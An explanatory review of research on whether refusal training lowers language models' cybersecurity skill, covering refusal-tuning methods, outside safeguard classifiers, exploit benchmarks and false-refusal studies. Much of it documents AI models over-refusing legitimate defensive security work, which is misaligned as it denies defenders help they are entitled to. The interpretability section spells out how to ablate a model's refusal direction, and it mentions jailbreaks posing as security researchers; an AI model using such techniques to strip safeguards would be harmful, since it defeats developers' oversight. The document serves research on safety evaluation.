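# Does refusal training weaken a language model's cybersecurity skill?

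## Refusal, skill and the ways a security score can fall

Refusal training, which some researchers call harmlessness tuning, teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, including requests for help with computer crime. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has learned language, code and general knowledge from a very large body of text. A good deal of ordinary security work resembles computer crime when described in text, so a model may refuse an engineer who asks how an attacker could break into the company's own web server. Researchers call this a false refusal because the request was legitimate.

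False refusals are easy to see, but it is harder to tell whether refusal training also makes a model worse at security work when it does answer. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and those same weights hold whatever the model has learned about software flaws. Refusal training could therefore damage cybersecurity competence, meaning measured success at tasks such as finding, explaining and repairing flaws. It could also leave that competence intact and only stop the model from showing it, so a low test score could have either cause.

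### How refusal training works

Most developers start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts, pair each with the response they want, and adjust the weights until the model is likely to produce such responses. To teach refusal, they mix in harmful prompts paired with polite refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, it is often enough for about 5% of the pairs to be refusals to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

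*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity that this training minimises as a weighted sum:

L = α × (loss on harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on benign prompts)

The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the desired response, which is a refusal for a harmful prompt and a proper answer for a benign one. The developer sets α between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more emphasis on safety and may make the model less useful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* states that adding refusal pairs typically does not degrade general capabilities. But general capability is an average over many kinds of task, and security tasks are unusually similar to the prompts that the model is learning to refuse. A general benchmark could easily fail to show a decline confined to security tasks.

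Reinforcement learning normally follows. In the version with human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted score. Constitutional AI, as *RISA* (2026) summarises it, replaces human labels for harmful output with a written set of principles. The model criticises and revises its own responses, trains on the revisions, and then also goes through reinforcement learning. Excessive safety tuning makes models refuse safe prompts.

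In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three open models and found that the method changes how a model computes refusal. No method met all three of their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general capability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. A result about one model's refusal training may therefore not apply to another's.

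A safeguard classifier is a separate system that reads requests or outputs and blocks or reroutes them. Unlike refusal training, it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The AI developer Anthropic relies on such classifiers for its strongest models. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), presents one underlying model in two forms. Fable is for general use, and when its classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, they send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos is for vetted users and has the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes how the classifiers work. A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block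 it. Lifting these safeguards does not remove refusal training, and Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

### What security tasks consist of

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. For example, a web application might open whatever file a user names without checking the name. A visitor could then request a file outside the intended folder, such as one that holds passwords. An exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants, in this case the file. A proof of concept only demonstrates that the flaw is real, often by making the program crash.

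Analysts classify flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the MITRE Corporation maintains. The careless file function would be classified as CWE-22, path traversal. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver has to break into a deliberately weak system and read out a secret string, the flag, which makes scoring simple. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Anthropic's system card, uses the same kind of scoring for 869 real vulnerabilities. The model gets the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must then capture a secret that it has no permission to read.

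*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests defensive work in a sequence of steps. The model first judges whether code is vulnerable, then gives the CWE label, the vulnerable lines and the root cause, and finally writes a patch. The patch must apply to the source code, the project must compile, the input that triggered the flaw must no longer do so, and the project's other tests must pass. Guessing helps much more at the start of this sequence than at the end, because random answers would get about half the judgements right on a balanced set of samples but would almost never repair a Java project.

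An attacker needs most of the same steps, since both sides have to find the flaw, understand it and trigger it, the attacker to get in and the defender to check that the patch works. An attacker may also work backwards from the patch to find the flaw in systems that nobody has updated yet. In the published rules for its classifiers, Anthropic treats all security capabilities as dual-use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers, and draws fine distinctions between them. It classes reverse engineering a piece of malware as benign but prohibits debugging one. Penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems, falls under high-risk dual use even though it is routine professional work. Whether the work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation, and a text prompt can seldom prove either.

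The model has only the wording to go on, and wording alone can determine whether it answers. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked the company's o3 model for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material in two ways. The model fully answered the version phrased like an engineering exercise but flatly refused the one with a blunter opening. Many security phrases are ambiguous too, and Yuan and colleagues cite "exploit this buffer overflow" as a request whose intent is open to interpretation.

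### Four causes of a low score

Open refusal is the simplest cause. The model declines, and the task scores zero.

A hedged answer is more awkward, because it looks like an attempt. The model describes the general type of flaw, recommends checking user input and never names the faulty line. Some models do this because developers trained them to. Yuan and colleagues argue that a choice between full compliance and outright refusal suits cybersecurity badly, since a high-level answer may be safe where a detailed one is not. For GPT-5 OpenAI adopted what they call safe-completions, in which the model gives "high-level, non-operational" guidance on restricted topics. During reinforcement learning each response to a safety-related prompt receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

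r = h × s

Suppose that a complete exploit scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while general advice scores 0.5 and 1. The exploit earns nothing and the advice earns 0.5, so training favours vague answers wherever detail would break the policy. The model may still know the details it leaves out. The vagueness is also inconsistent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of how models adjust their help to a user's intent, found that models can flip their behaviour after a minor paraphrase.

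Most people who see a low score assume that the model lacks skill: it reads the code, picks a line and is wrong. When a model works as an agent, running commands and inspecting files over many steps, it can also fail for more mundane reasons, such as formatting its tool calls incorrectly. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) give every failed run one of fourteen labels, which distinguish strict refusal, partial refusal and suppressed action from tool failure and lack of capability. In their view, a lower success rate is evidence that safety training suppressed something only if the record of the run shows a refusal, a suppressed action or an omission at a particular security step.

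The remaining cause of a low score is a block from outside the model, which can make a very strong model look mediocre. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on flaws in the Firefox browser. Fable 5.1 has identical weights, but its classifiers fired consistently across the cyber capability tests, and Anthropic says it performs nearly as well as the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Fable's score on those tasks would therefore mostly reflect the skill of Opus 4.8.

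Users of Anthropic's apps see a notice when a switch happens, but an evaluator can still be misled. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover files and search results as well as the user's message, so the code under test can trigger them. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Programs that call the model directly receive a machine-readable stop reason instead. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives its value as "refusal", which is also the usual word for a model itself declining a request. An evaluator who confuses the two will blame refusal training for something that happened outside the model. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by running open models on their own machines with no outside filters.

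### Coverage and answer quality

Li and colleagues split a model's usefulness on a task into two factors:

utility = coverage × answer quality

Coverage is the share of tasks on which the model gives a usable answer, and answer quality is the success rate among those answers. For example, if model A refuses 30 of 100 tasks and gets 40% of the other 70 right, it gives 28 correct answers. If model B refuses none and gets 28% right, it also gives 28 correct answers. The two models have the same headline score, but model A could raise its score by refusing less, while model B could do so only by answering more accurately.

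Refusals and outside blocks reduce coverage, and missing skill mostly reduces quality. Hedged answers can reduce either one, depending on the test. A vague paragraph is unusable if the task requires line numbers, so it lowers coverage. If the task requires a yes or a no, an evasive "no obvious problem" counts as a usable but wrong answer, which lowers quality. Two evaluators could therefore attribute the same behaviour to different factors without either making a mistake.

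Quality can also change when skill has not. Suppose model A's 30 refusals fell on the hardest tasks, and it would solve 6 of them if it did not refuse. It would then have 34 correct answers out of 100, and its measured quality would drop from 40% to 34% with no loss of skill. The fair comparison uses only the 70 tasks it answered both times.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Researchers can test whether refusal training weakens cybersecurity skill by using open models, whose weights anyone may download and edit. They take a stock model, the model as its developer released it, and weaken its refusal direction, a direction in the internal activations that makes refusal more likely when present. This produces a refusal-ablated model, which many sources call "abliterated". They then run both versions on the same tasks under the same conditions to get a paired comparison.

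If refusal only blocks the use of a skill that remains intact, removing refusal restores coverage without changing quality. Model A's coverage would rise from 70% to 100%, its quality would stay at 40% (assuming the refused tasks are as hard as the others), and its score would rise from 28% to 40%.

The damage hypothesis holds that refusal training destroyed some of the skill, a loss of answer quality that researchers call degradation. Removing refusal would not restore the lost skill, so coverage would rise to 100% while quality stayed at 40%. The gate hypothesis predicts the same result, so a paired comparison cannot tell the two apart. Distinguishing them requires a version of the model that never had refusal training. If that version reached 55% quality, the missing 15 points would be degradation. Developers can check this. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models during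 training and has outside testers examine versions with and without harmlessness training. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the safety method, and the same design would work with refusal training left out of one of them. Outside researchers mostly have to use edited models.

Entanglement means that the features or weights that produce refusal overlap with those that produce security skill, so changing one changes the other. If the two are entangled, removing refusal should change the quality of answers, for better or worse, even on neutrally worded tasks. Neutral wording is essential because a request for an ordinary code review contains little that would trigger refusal. If refusal were only a gate, removing it should make almost no difference there. A rise in quality on prompts full of attack terms would be much weaker evidence of entanglement, because removing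 refusal may simply have replaced hedged answers with specific ones.

Even on neutral tasks, a change in score after refusal is removed may have other causes. David and Gervais warn that refusal-ablated models are imperfect counterfactuals, since the weight edit, later fine-tuning, a changed prompt template or compression of the weights may alter more than refusal. They attribute a gap to a security-specific effect of safety training only if the less restricted model succeeds more often, the stock model shows more refusals, suppressed actions or security-specific omissions, the losses occur at necessary security steps, and ordinary coding tasks show no comparable gap. The comparison with ordinary coding is also needed when the edited model does worse, because an edit that harmed all of the model's programming would otherwise look like entanglement.

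## How often models refuse legitimate security work

### The false refusal rate

*CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a suite of security tests for language models, introduced the false refusal rate. An earlier version of the suite had measured whether models would help with cyberattacks, but many requests of that kind are ambiguous. Intruders scan a network's ports to find out which services accept connections, and so do the administrators who run the network. The 2024 suite therefore added a set of borderline prompts, which look malicious but are benign and cover a wide range of security topics. The false refusal rate is the share of them that a model declines:

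false refusal rate = benign borderline prompts refused / all benign borderline prompts

Several models refused less than 15% of legitimate requests, while codellama-70B, a model for writing code, refused 70%. Those models are long out of date, but later test sets use this measure's way of weighing safety against usefulness, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts.

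The rate means little by itself, because a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect zero. *CyberSecEval 2* therefore plotted it against each model's response to real attack requests. *CyberDualEval* (2026) puts both sides into one number:

refusal quality = correct compliance rate + correct refusal rate − 1

A model that refuses everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that answers everything (1 + 0 − 1). One that helps with 90% of legitimate requests and refuses 80% of harmful ones scores 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The formula applies equally to a model and to a provider's outside filter, so the score alone does not show which of them refused a request.

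### Requests from a student defence competition

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied requests that people made while defending live systems. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The requests come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams keep a network running while professional attackers try to break in, so every request is legitimate.

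The set has 2,390 conversations with three models from 2024, and each conversation has one prompt and one response. Of the responses, 291 (12.2%) counted as refusals. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

A program assigned all the labels by matching text patterns. It counted a response as a refusal if the response contained a phrase such as "I can't help", "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". It marked a prompt as containing offensive terminology if the prompt contained any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass", and as stating authorisation if it contained terms such as "blue team", "authorized" or "competition". It used other patterns to sort prompts into eight kinds of task.

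The models refused 30.5% of the prompts with offensive terminology and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. System hardening, which means closing off weak points in a computer's configuration, had the highest refusal rate at 43.8%. Malware analysis followed at 34.3%, then vulnerability assessment at 22.7% and incident response at 18.9%. The models refused no requests for help with log analysis.

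The malware figure may be unreliable because the program counted any response containing the words "potentially malicious" as a refusal, and a helpful answer about a suspicious file may well contain them. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program had flagged 50% as refusals, while the researchers counted 35% and agreed with the program on 80% of the responses. So about 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals, and about 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were.

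The true refusal rates could be higher than those Campbell and colleagues report, although they conclude that their rates are upper bounds. The full set contains far more unflagged responses than flagged ones, so missed refusals can offset false flags. At the same error rates, the program would have wrongly flagged about 100 responses and missed about 105 real refusals, leaving the overall refusal rate near 12%. The comparison between tasks is less reliable, because false flags are probably most common where a good answer has to discuss malicious software. Some of the task rates may also be based on very few prompts. A rate of 43.8%, for example, could come from as few as 16 prompts, 7 of which were refused.

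It is also unclear what the 12.2% refusal rate includes. In the paper, the figure combines open refusals with degraded assistance, defined as generic guidance without actionable detail. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post on the company's site, instead describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and adds that counting degraded answers would raise the rate. The published patterns fit the post better, because none of them would catch a vague answer that lacks a disclaimer, so the study probably misses most degraded answers.

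### What the models reacted to

The ratio of 2.72 mixes the effect of offensive terminology with the effect of the task. Campbell and colleagues compare prompts that contain this terminology with the rest of the data set and describe the two groups as semantically equivalent. But a student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from a student who does not. One of the patterns for vulnerability assessment is the word "exploit", which makes the two effects even harder to separate.

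The eleven words also account for fewer of the refusals than the ratio suggests. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained any of them, and that these prompts produced about 37 of the 291 refusals. Nearly nine in ten refusals were of prompts with none of the words.

Another analysis in the same paper offers some support for this. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether the model would refuse in each conversation, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used attack words and authorisation signals together scored only 0.572. Those that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, scored 0.827. The researchers infer that the models refuse requests whose meaning is close to harmful content, whatever words the requests use. That seems plausible, but embeddings also capture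 topic, so they would also predict the program's errors if it had mislabelled many good answers about malware as refusals.

### Does stating authorisation cause refusals?

Surprisingly, the models refused students more often when they said they were allowed to do what they were asking about. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with such a claim and 11.6% of those without. They refused 50.0% of prompts that contained both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, against 28.7% of those with an attack word alone. Campbell and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may treat a mention of authority as a sign that the request is sensitive. Alternatively, it may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often pose as security researchers in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal training.

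The raw difference cannot establish that mentioning authorisation had any effect, because students did not mention it at random. Someone who wants a tool for guessing passwords has more reason to explain themselves than someone who wants help searching a log file. The list of signals is also flawed because it includes "pentest", short for penetration test, and "defender", which would also match Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software. The 50.0% figure rests on roughly ten prompts, judging by the other published rates.

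The paper also reports a better-designed experiment, in which a language model rewrote prompts to remove the authorisation while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If nothing else had changed, the drop would be causal evidence that stating authorisation increases refusals. In the example the paper prints, however, the rewrite still gave a legitimate purpose in different words. The student had asked for a tool that tries default passwords on web applications, and gave a competition try-out and team training as the reasons. The rewrite mentioned a cybersecurity challenge and a wish to improve skills. Llama refused the original and answered the rewrite.

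It is also unclear which prompts were rewritten. Both the paper and Campbell's post refer to refused prompts, but a set of only those would have a starting refusal rate of 100%, not 21.8%. Perhaps the researchers rewrote the refused prompts and counted the rest as still answered, in which case the rate could only fall. Some refused prompts would probably have been answered on a second try even without rewriting, because language models vary in their responses to the same prompt. To separate this effect from that of the rewriting, the researchers would need a control in which they resubmitted the original prompts unchanged.

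If they rewrote every prompt that had an authorisation signal, the weakness is the small sample. There were only about 130 such prompts, so the drop amounts to roughly ten refusals. A simple test that treats the two sets as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A paired test would be more appropriate and might give a clearer answer, but it requires the results for individual prompts.

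No experiment tested whether attack words cause refusals. Campbell and colleagues introduce the rewriting as a way to establish this, but they instructed the rewriting model to keep the attack words and remove only the authorisation. Their data support the more modest conclusion that stating authorisation did not reliably reduce refusals in these three models and may have increased them.

Newer models may well behave differently. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a failing close to the opposite of over-refusal. In Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's reviewers found, the damage a request could do counted for more than the purpose the user gave. How a model treats claims of authorisation evidently depends on its training.

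The harm a refusal does also depends on who receives it. A student can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated agents, which may fail silently halfway through an incident, and whose standing instructions are likely to include a statement that they have authorisation. How much refusals harmed the students is unknown. The researchers planned to correlate each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but their results section doesn't report the correlation.

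### Refusal rates in recent Claude models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, gives more recent figures on how a model itself handles security requests. Anthropic tested the model in Claude Code, its coding agent, on 61 legitimate prompts, such as running network reconnaissance tools or analysing the output of a penetration test, and 61 malicious ones, running each prompt ten times. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.12% of the legitimate runs and refused 95.08% of the malicious ones. Opus 4.7, its predecessor, scored 91.83% and 91.15%, so the newer model refused more malicious requests without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones.

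Some of the remaining 8% may be failures of other kinds, since the card reports the success rate, not the refusal rate. By comparison, Opus 4.8 refused only 0.36% of benign prompts across 16 sensitive policy areas when accessed directly through the API. The two tests differ in format and in what they count, but benign and harmful requests seem unusually hard for a model to tell apart in security.

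Anthropic ran its agent tests of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 assisted with dual-use and benign security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. Because those safeguards were off, the results reflect the model's own behaviour and are relevant to refusal training, although they measure willingness more than skill.

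### Why developers test with safeguards off

Refusals drag down capability scores because evaluators usually count them as failures. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, the first refusal that the software detects ends the attempt. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, a failed attempt of this kind stays in the headline score, and the refusal rate appears separately as:

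refusal rate = 100 × R / N

N is the number of scored attempts, and R is the number that failed with a refusal. The detector looks for apologies and policy phrases in the model's text and for a content-filter signal from the provider. R therefore includes both the model's own refusals and blocks by the provider's filter.

The utility score in *CyberDualEval* similarly divides successes by all permitted requests, including those the model refused and those on which it ran out of budget. This is the right figure for a company choosing a security tool, since a refused task is of no use to it. But it is a poor measure of skill, because it combines how often the model answers with the quality of its answers.

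Developers get around the problem in two ways. Safeguards-off testing disables only the classifiers outside the model, so the model itself can still refuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Helpful-only testing uses a version of the model with little or no training to refuse. Anthropic says in one place that the helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 has no safeguards, and in another that it has reduced harmlessness training, so it may still refuse some requests.

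A test from outside cybersecurity shows how much refusals can affect what an evaluation measures. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.8 could run a covert influence campaign on a simulated social media platform, using 70 success criteria per scenario. The helpful-only version met 73.3% of them in a voter-suppression scenario and 55.1% in one about stirring up political division. The finished model refused essentially from the first turn, so testing it alone would have revealed nothing about what it could do. The comparison also can't show whether training had weakened the model's skill, because the finished model produced no work to compare.

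### Cyber scores with and without safeguards

The Opus 4.8 card also clearly shows outside blocks hiding a difference in skill. Anthropic says the model is somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, and comparable to it when they are on. The table covers two of the tests. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the model must reproduce a known flaw from a general description. In the Firefox test, it must turn crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it earns partial credit for controlling a register, a small store inside the processor.

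| Measure | Opus 4.7, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 4.7, safeguards on | Opus 4.8, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: flaws reproduced on the first attempt | 73.1% | 78.8% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Firefox: full working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Firefox: register control or better | 35.2% | 68.8% | 0% | 0% |

With safeguards on, the models look comparable mainly because both score close to zero. On CyberGym, the more capable model scores lower because the safeguards affect it more. A reader who saw only those two scores might well conclude that Anthropic's training had made Opus 4.8 worse at security.

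The pattern is similar on ExploitBench, where models write exploits for 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and earn up to 16 points for the abilities an exploit achieves. In the plain version of the test, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.02 points and Opus 4.7 averaged 3.46. The safeguards blocked the vast majority of this work for both models. OSS-Fuzz, where models look for flaws in open-source projects without hints, is an exception to the general improvement, as the two models were about equally capable. Opus 4.8 got programs to write outside the memory they had set aside on 18.1% of targets without safeguards and on 4.9% with them.

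The safeguards are classifiers outside the model that block exploit development by default, and the model's weights are the same whether they are on or off. The classifiers therefore caused the gaps between the safeguards-on and safeguards-off scores, including the fall from 78.8% to 1.0%, by blocking work. These gaps don't show whether refusal training weakened the model.

More recent cards mostly omit results with safeguards on. Anthropic publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1 because its classifiers route cyber work to Opus 4.8. It also warns that its Mythos 5.1 results, measured with safeguards off, may not be comparable with public leaderboards that test models as vendors deploy them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November 2026 release.

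The newest published scores come from CVE Rediscovery, an Anthropic benchmark of 1,829 vulnerabilities that were already public. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue of known flaws in particular products. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the vulnerabilities and that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. The 8.3-point gap is between two different models, so it cannot measure the effect of either one's safeguards. It probably reflects a difference in skill, although differences in the models' own refusals could contribute.

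Outside blocks can also change a lot between releases. Anthropic gave Opus 5, released in July 2026, the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that users could look for vulnerabilities in source code. It later extended this permission to Fable 5.1. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Users could easily mistake such changes for the model itself becoming more willing to help.

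Safeguards-off scores put an upper limit on how much refusal training can have lowered a model's score. Mythos 5.1 has had refusal training and still produced full exploits in 98% of the Firefox trials. Without that training, it could have scored at most two percentage points higher, whether by refusing less or by exploiting flaws more skilfully. By the same reasoning, refusal training can have lowered CVE Rediscovery scores by at most 10.4 points for Mythos 5.2 and 18.7 points for Opus 5.5.

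These limits are tight only where the model already succeeds almost every time, and subtle damage would be more likely to appear on harder tasks. On ExploitBench, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved full control of the program in 222 of 410 runs. Refusals or lost skill could explain many of the other 188 runs, but so could the difficulty of getting past Chrome's defences.

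## How refusal is represented inside a model

Anyone with an open model's weights can record the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. This kind of work, called interpretability, can test whether refusal and skill overlap inside a model, though the results are harder to understand than they first appear.

### Activations and the residual stream

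A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. In many models with about 8 billion weights the list has 4,096 entries. It passes through a few dozen layers, and each layer adds something to it:

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, processes each token separately. The layers only add to each token's list of numbers, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

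An activation can also be treated as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in this space. On this view, a later layer detects a concept by multiplying the activation and the concept's direction entry by entry and adding up the results. A large total, called a dot product, means the concept is strongly present.

### The refusal direction

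To find the direction for refusal, researchers compare average activations on two sets of prompts:

r = (mean activation on refused prompts − mean activation on accepted prompts) / length of that difference

Averaging cancels out most of what is specific to individual prompts, and dividing by the length gives r a length of 1. Any other systematic difference between the two sets also ends up in r. If the refused prompts were all about chemistry and the accepted ones about cooking, r would partly represent the difference between those topics.

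Ablation removes the part of an activation h that lies along r:

h′ = h − (h·r) r

Researchers remove the direction throughout the model, since later layers could otherwise add it back. If the model then stops refusing, the direction was part of what caused it to refuse.

### A worked example of entanglement

Suppose activations had only two entries, with h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0). The dot product h·r is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so ablation gives (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4).

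Suppose the model also has a skill, such as spotting a missing input check, which it reads along a direction s. If s = (0, 1), the reading is 4 both before and after ablation, because s is at right angles to the refusal direction. If s = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 before ablation and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 after it. The skill loses 36% of its signal because its direction overlaps with the refusal direction, which is what entanglement means in geometric terms.

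The size of the loss is a product:

loss = (h·r) × (s·r) = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8

The first factor is how strongly the prompt activates refusal, and the second is the overlap, so ablation causes almost no loss on a prompt that barely activates refusal, however large the overlap. With h = (0.1, 4), ablation lowers the reading only from 3.26 to 3.2. If the activation points slightly away from refusal, as with h = (−1, 4), ablation raises the reading from 2.6 to 3.2, so entanglement can also make an edited model better at a task.

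Neutrally worded tasks may activate the refusal direction so weakly that a real overlap has little effect, so they can miss entanglement. A null result on such tasks is good evidence against entanglement only if the security content itself activates the direction.

### The single-direction result of 2024

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues tested this idea on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and ablating one direction in each model sharply reduced the refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B normally lists three health benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added it declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

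The researchers also ran general tests before and after ablation. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, GSM8K has school-level math problems, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions. The table lists scores for the stock model first, then for the refusal-ablated model.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |
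| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |

Across all 13 models, the average loss was about 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.8 on GSM8K. Most of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, losing 6.3 points on GSM8K.

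TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 3.2 points on average. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test covers topics close to those that models refuse, including conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. For example, when a question assumes that the government is hiding alien ships, the unmodified Llama 3 8B rejects the premise. Rejecting a premise is different from refusing to answer, but a model may well use some of the same mechanisms for both.

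Of the three tests, TruthfulQA is probably the best guide to security work, because both border on what models refuse. The near-zero changes on mathematics and general knowledge are weak evidence about such tasks. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know what their direction represents. It makes refusal more likely, but it could equally represent "harm" or "danger".

### Several directions for refusal

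Later work found that refusal has more structure than one direction can capture. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all directions made by adding a few basic directions in positive amounts.

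They also found that ablating one refusal direction weakened another in later layers, even though the two were at right angles. In the two-dimensional example, removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 1) untouched, but a real model's later layers mix directions through non-linear steps. Ablating a refusal direction could weaken a skill in the same way, so a small overlap at one layer doesn't prove that refusal and skill are independent.

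Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which two directions count as independent only if ablating either one leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this standard. Ablating them together suppressed more refusals than ablating one, which suggests that they belong to different mechanisms.

Their TruthfulQA results help show how much of the drop in score comes from entanglement and how much from careless editing. The optimisation rewarded directions whose removal left answers to harmless prompts unchanged. In Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the direction found by averaging cut the TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the optimised direction cut it only to 67.9. Across seven models, the drop was on average 40% smaller with the optimised direction. A good part of the drop therefore came from the choice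 of direction and was avoidable. The remaining 60% may reflect real entanglement, or the optimised direction may still be imprecise.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven categories of refusal, including safety refusals, refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities and refusals of requests that are too vague. Each category has its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all the categories share a core of refusal features, and each also has its own features that shape the style of the refusal. There is also evidence that refusals of cybersecurity requests are partly separate from refusals in other domains.

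### Harmfulness, knowledge and refusal

A model could have one internal signal for "this is harmful" and another for "decline". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for these signals at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that separate the instruction from the reply.

The model's mistakes were the most informative cases. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations close to those of other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused had activations close to those of other harmless ones. At the end of the formatting tokens, activations instead grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the request. In some false refusals, then, the model seems to represent the request as harmless and refuse it anyway.

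To test causation, the researchers also appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

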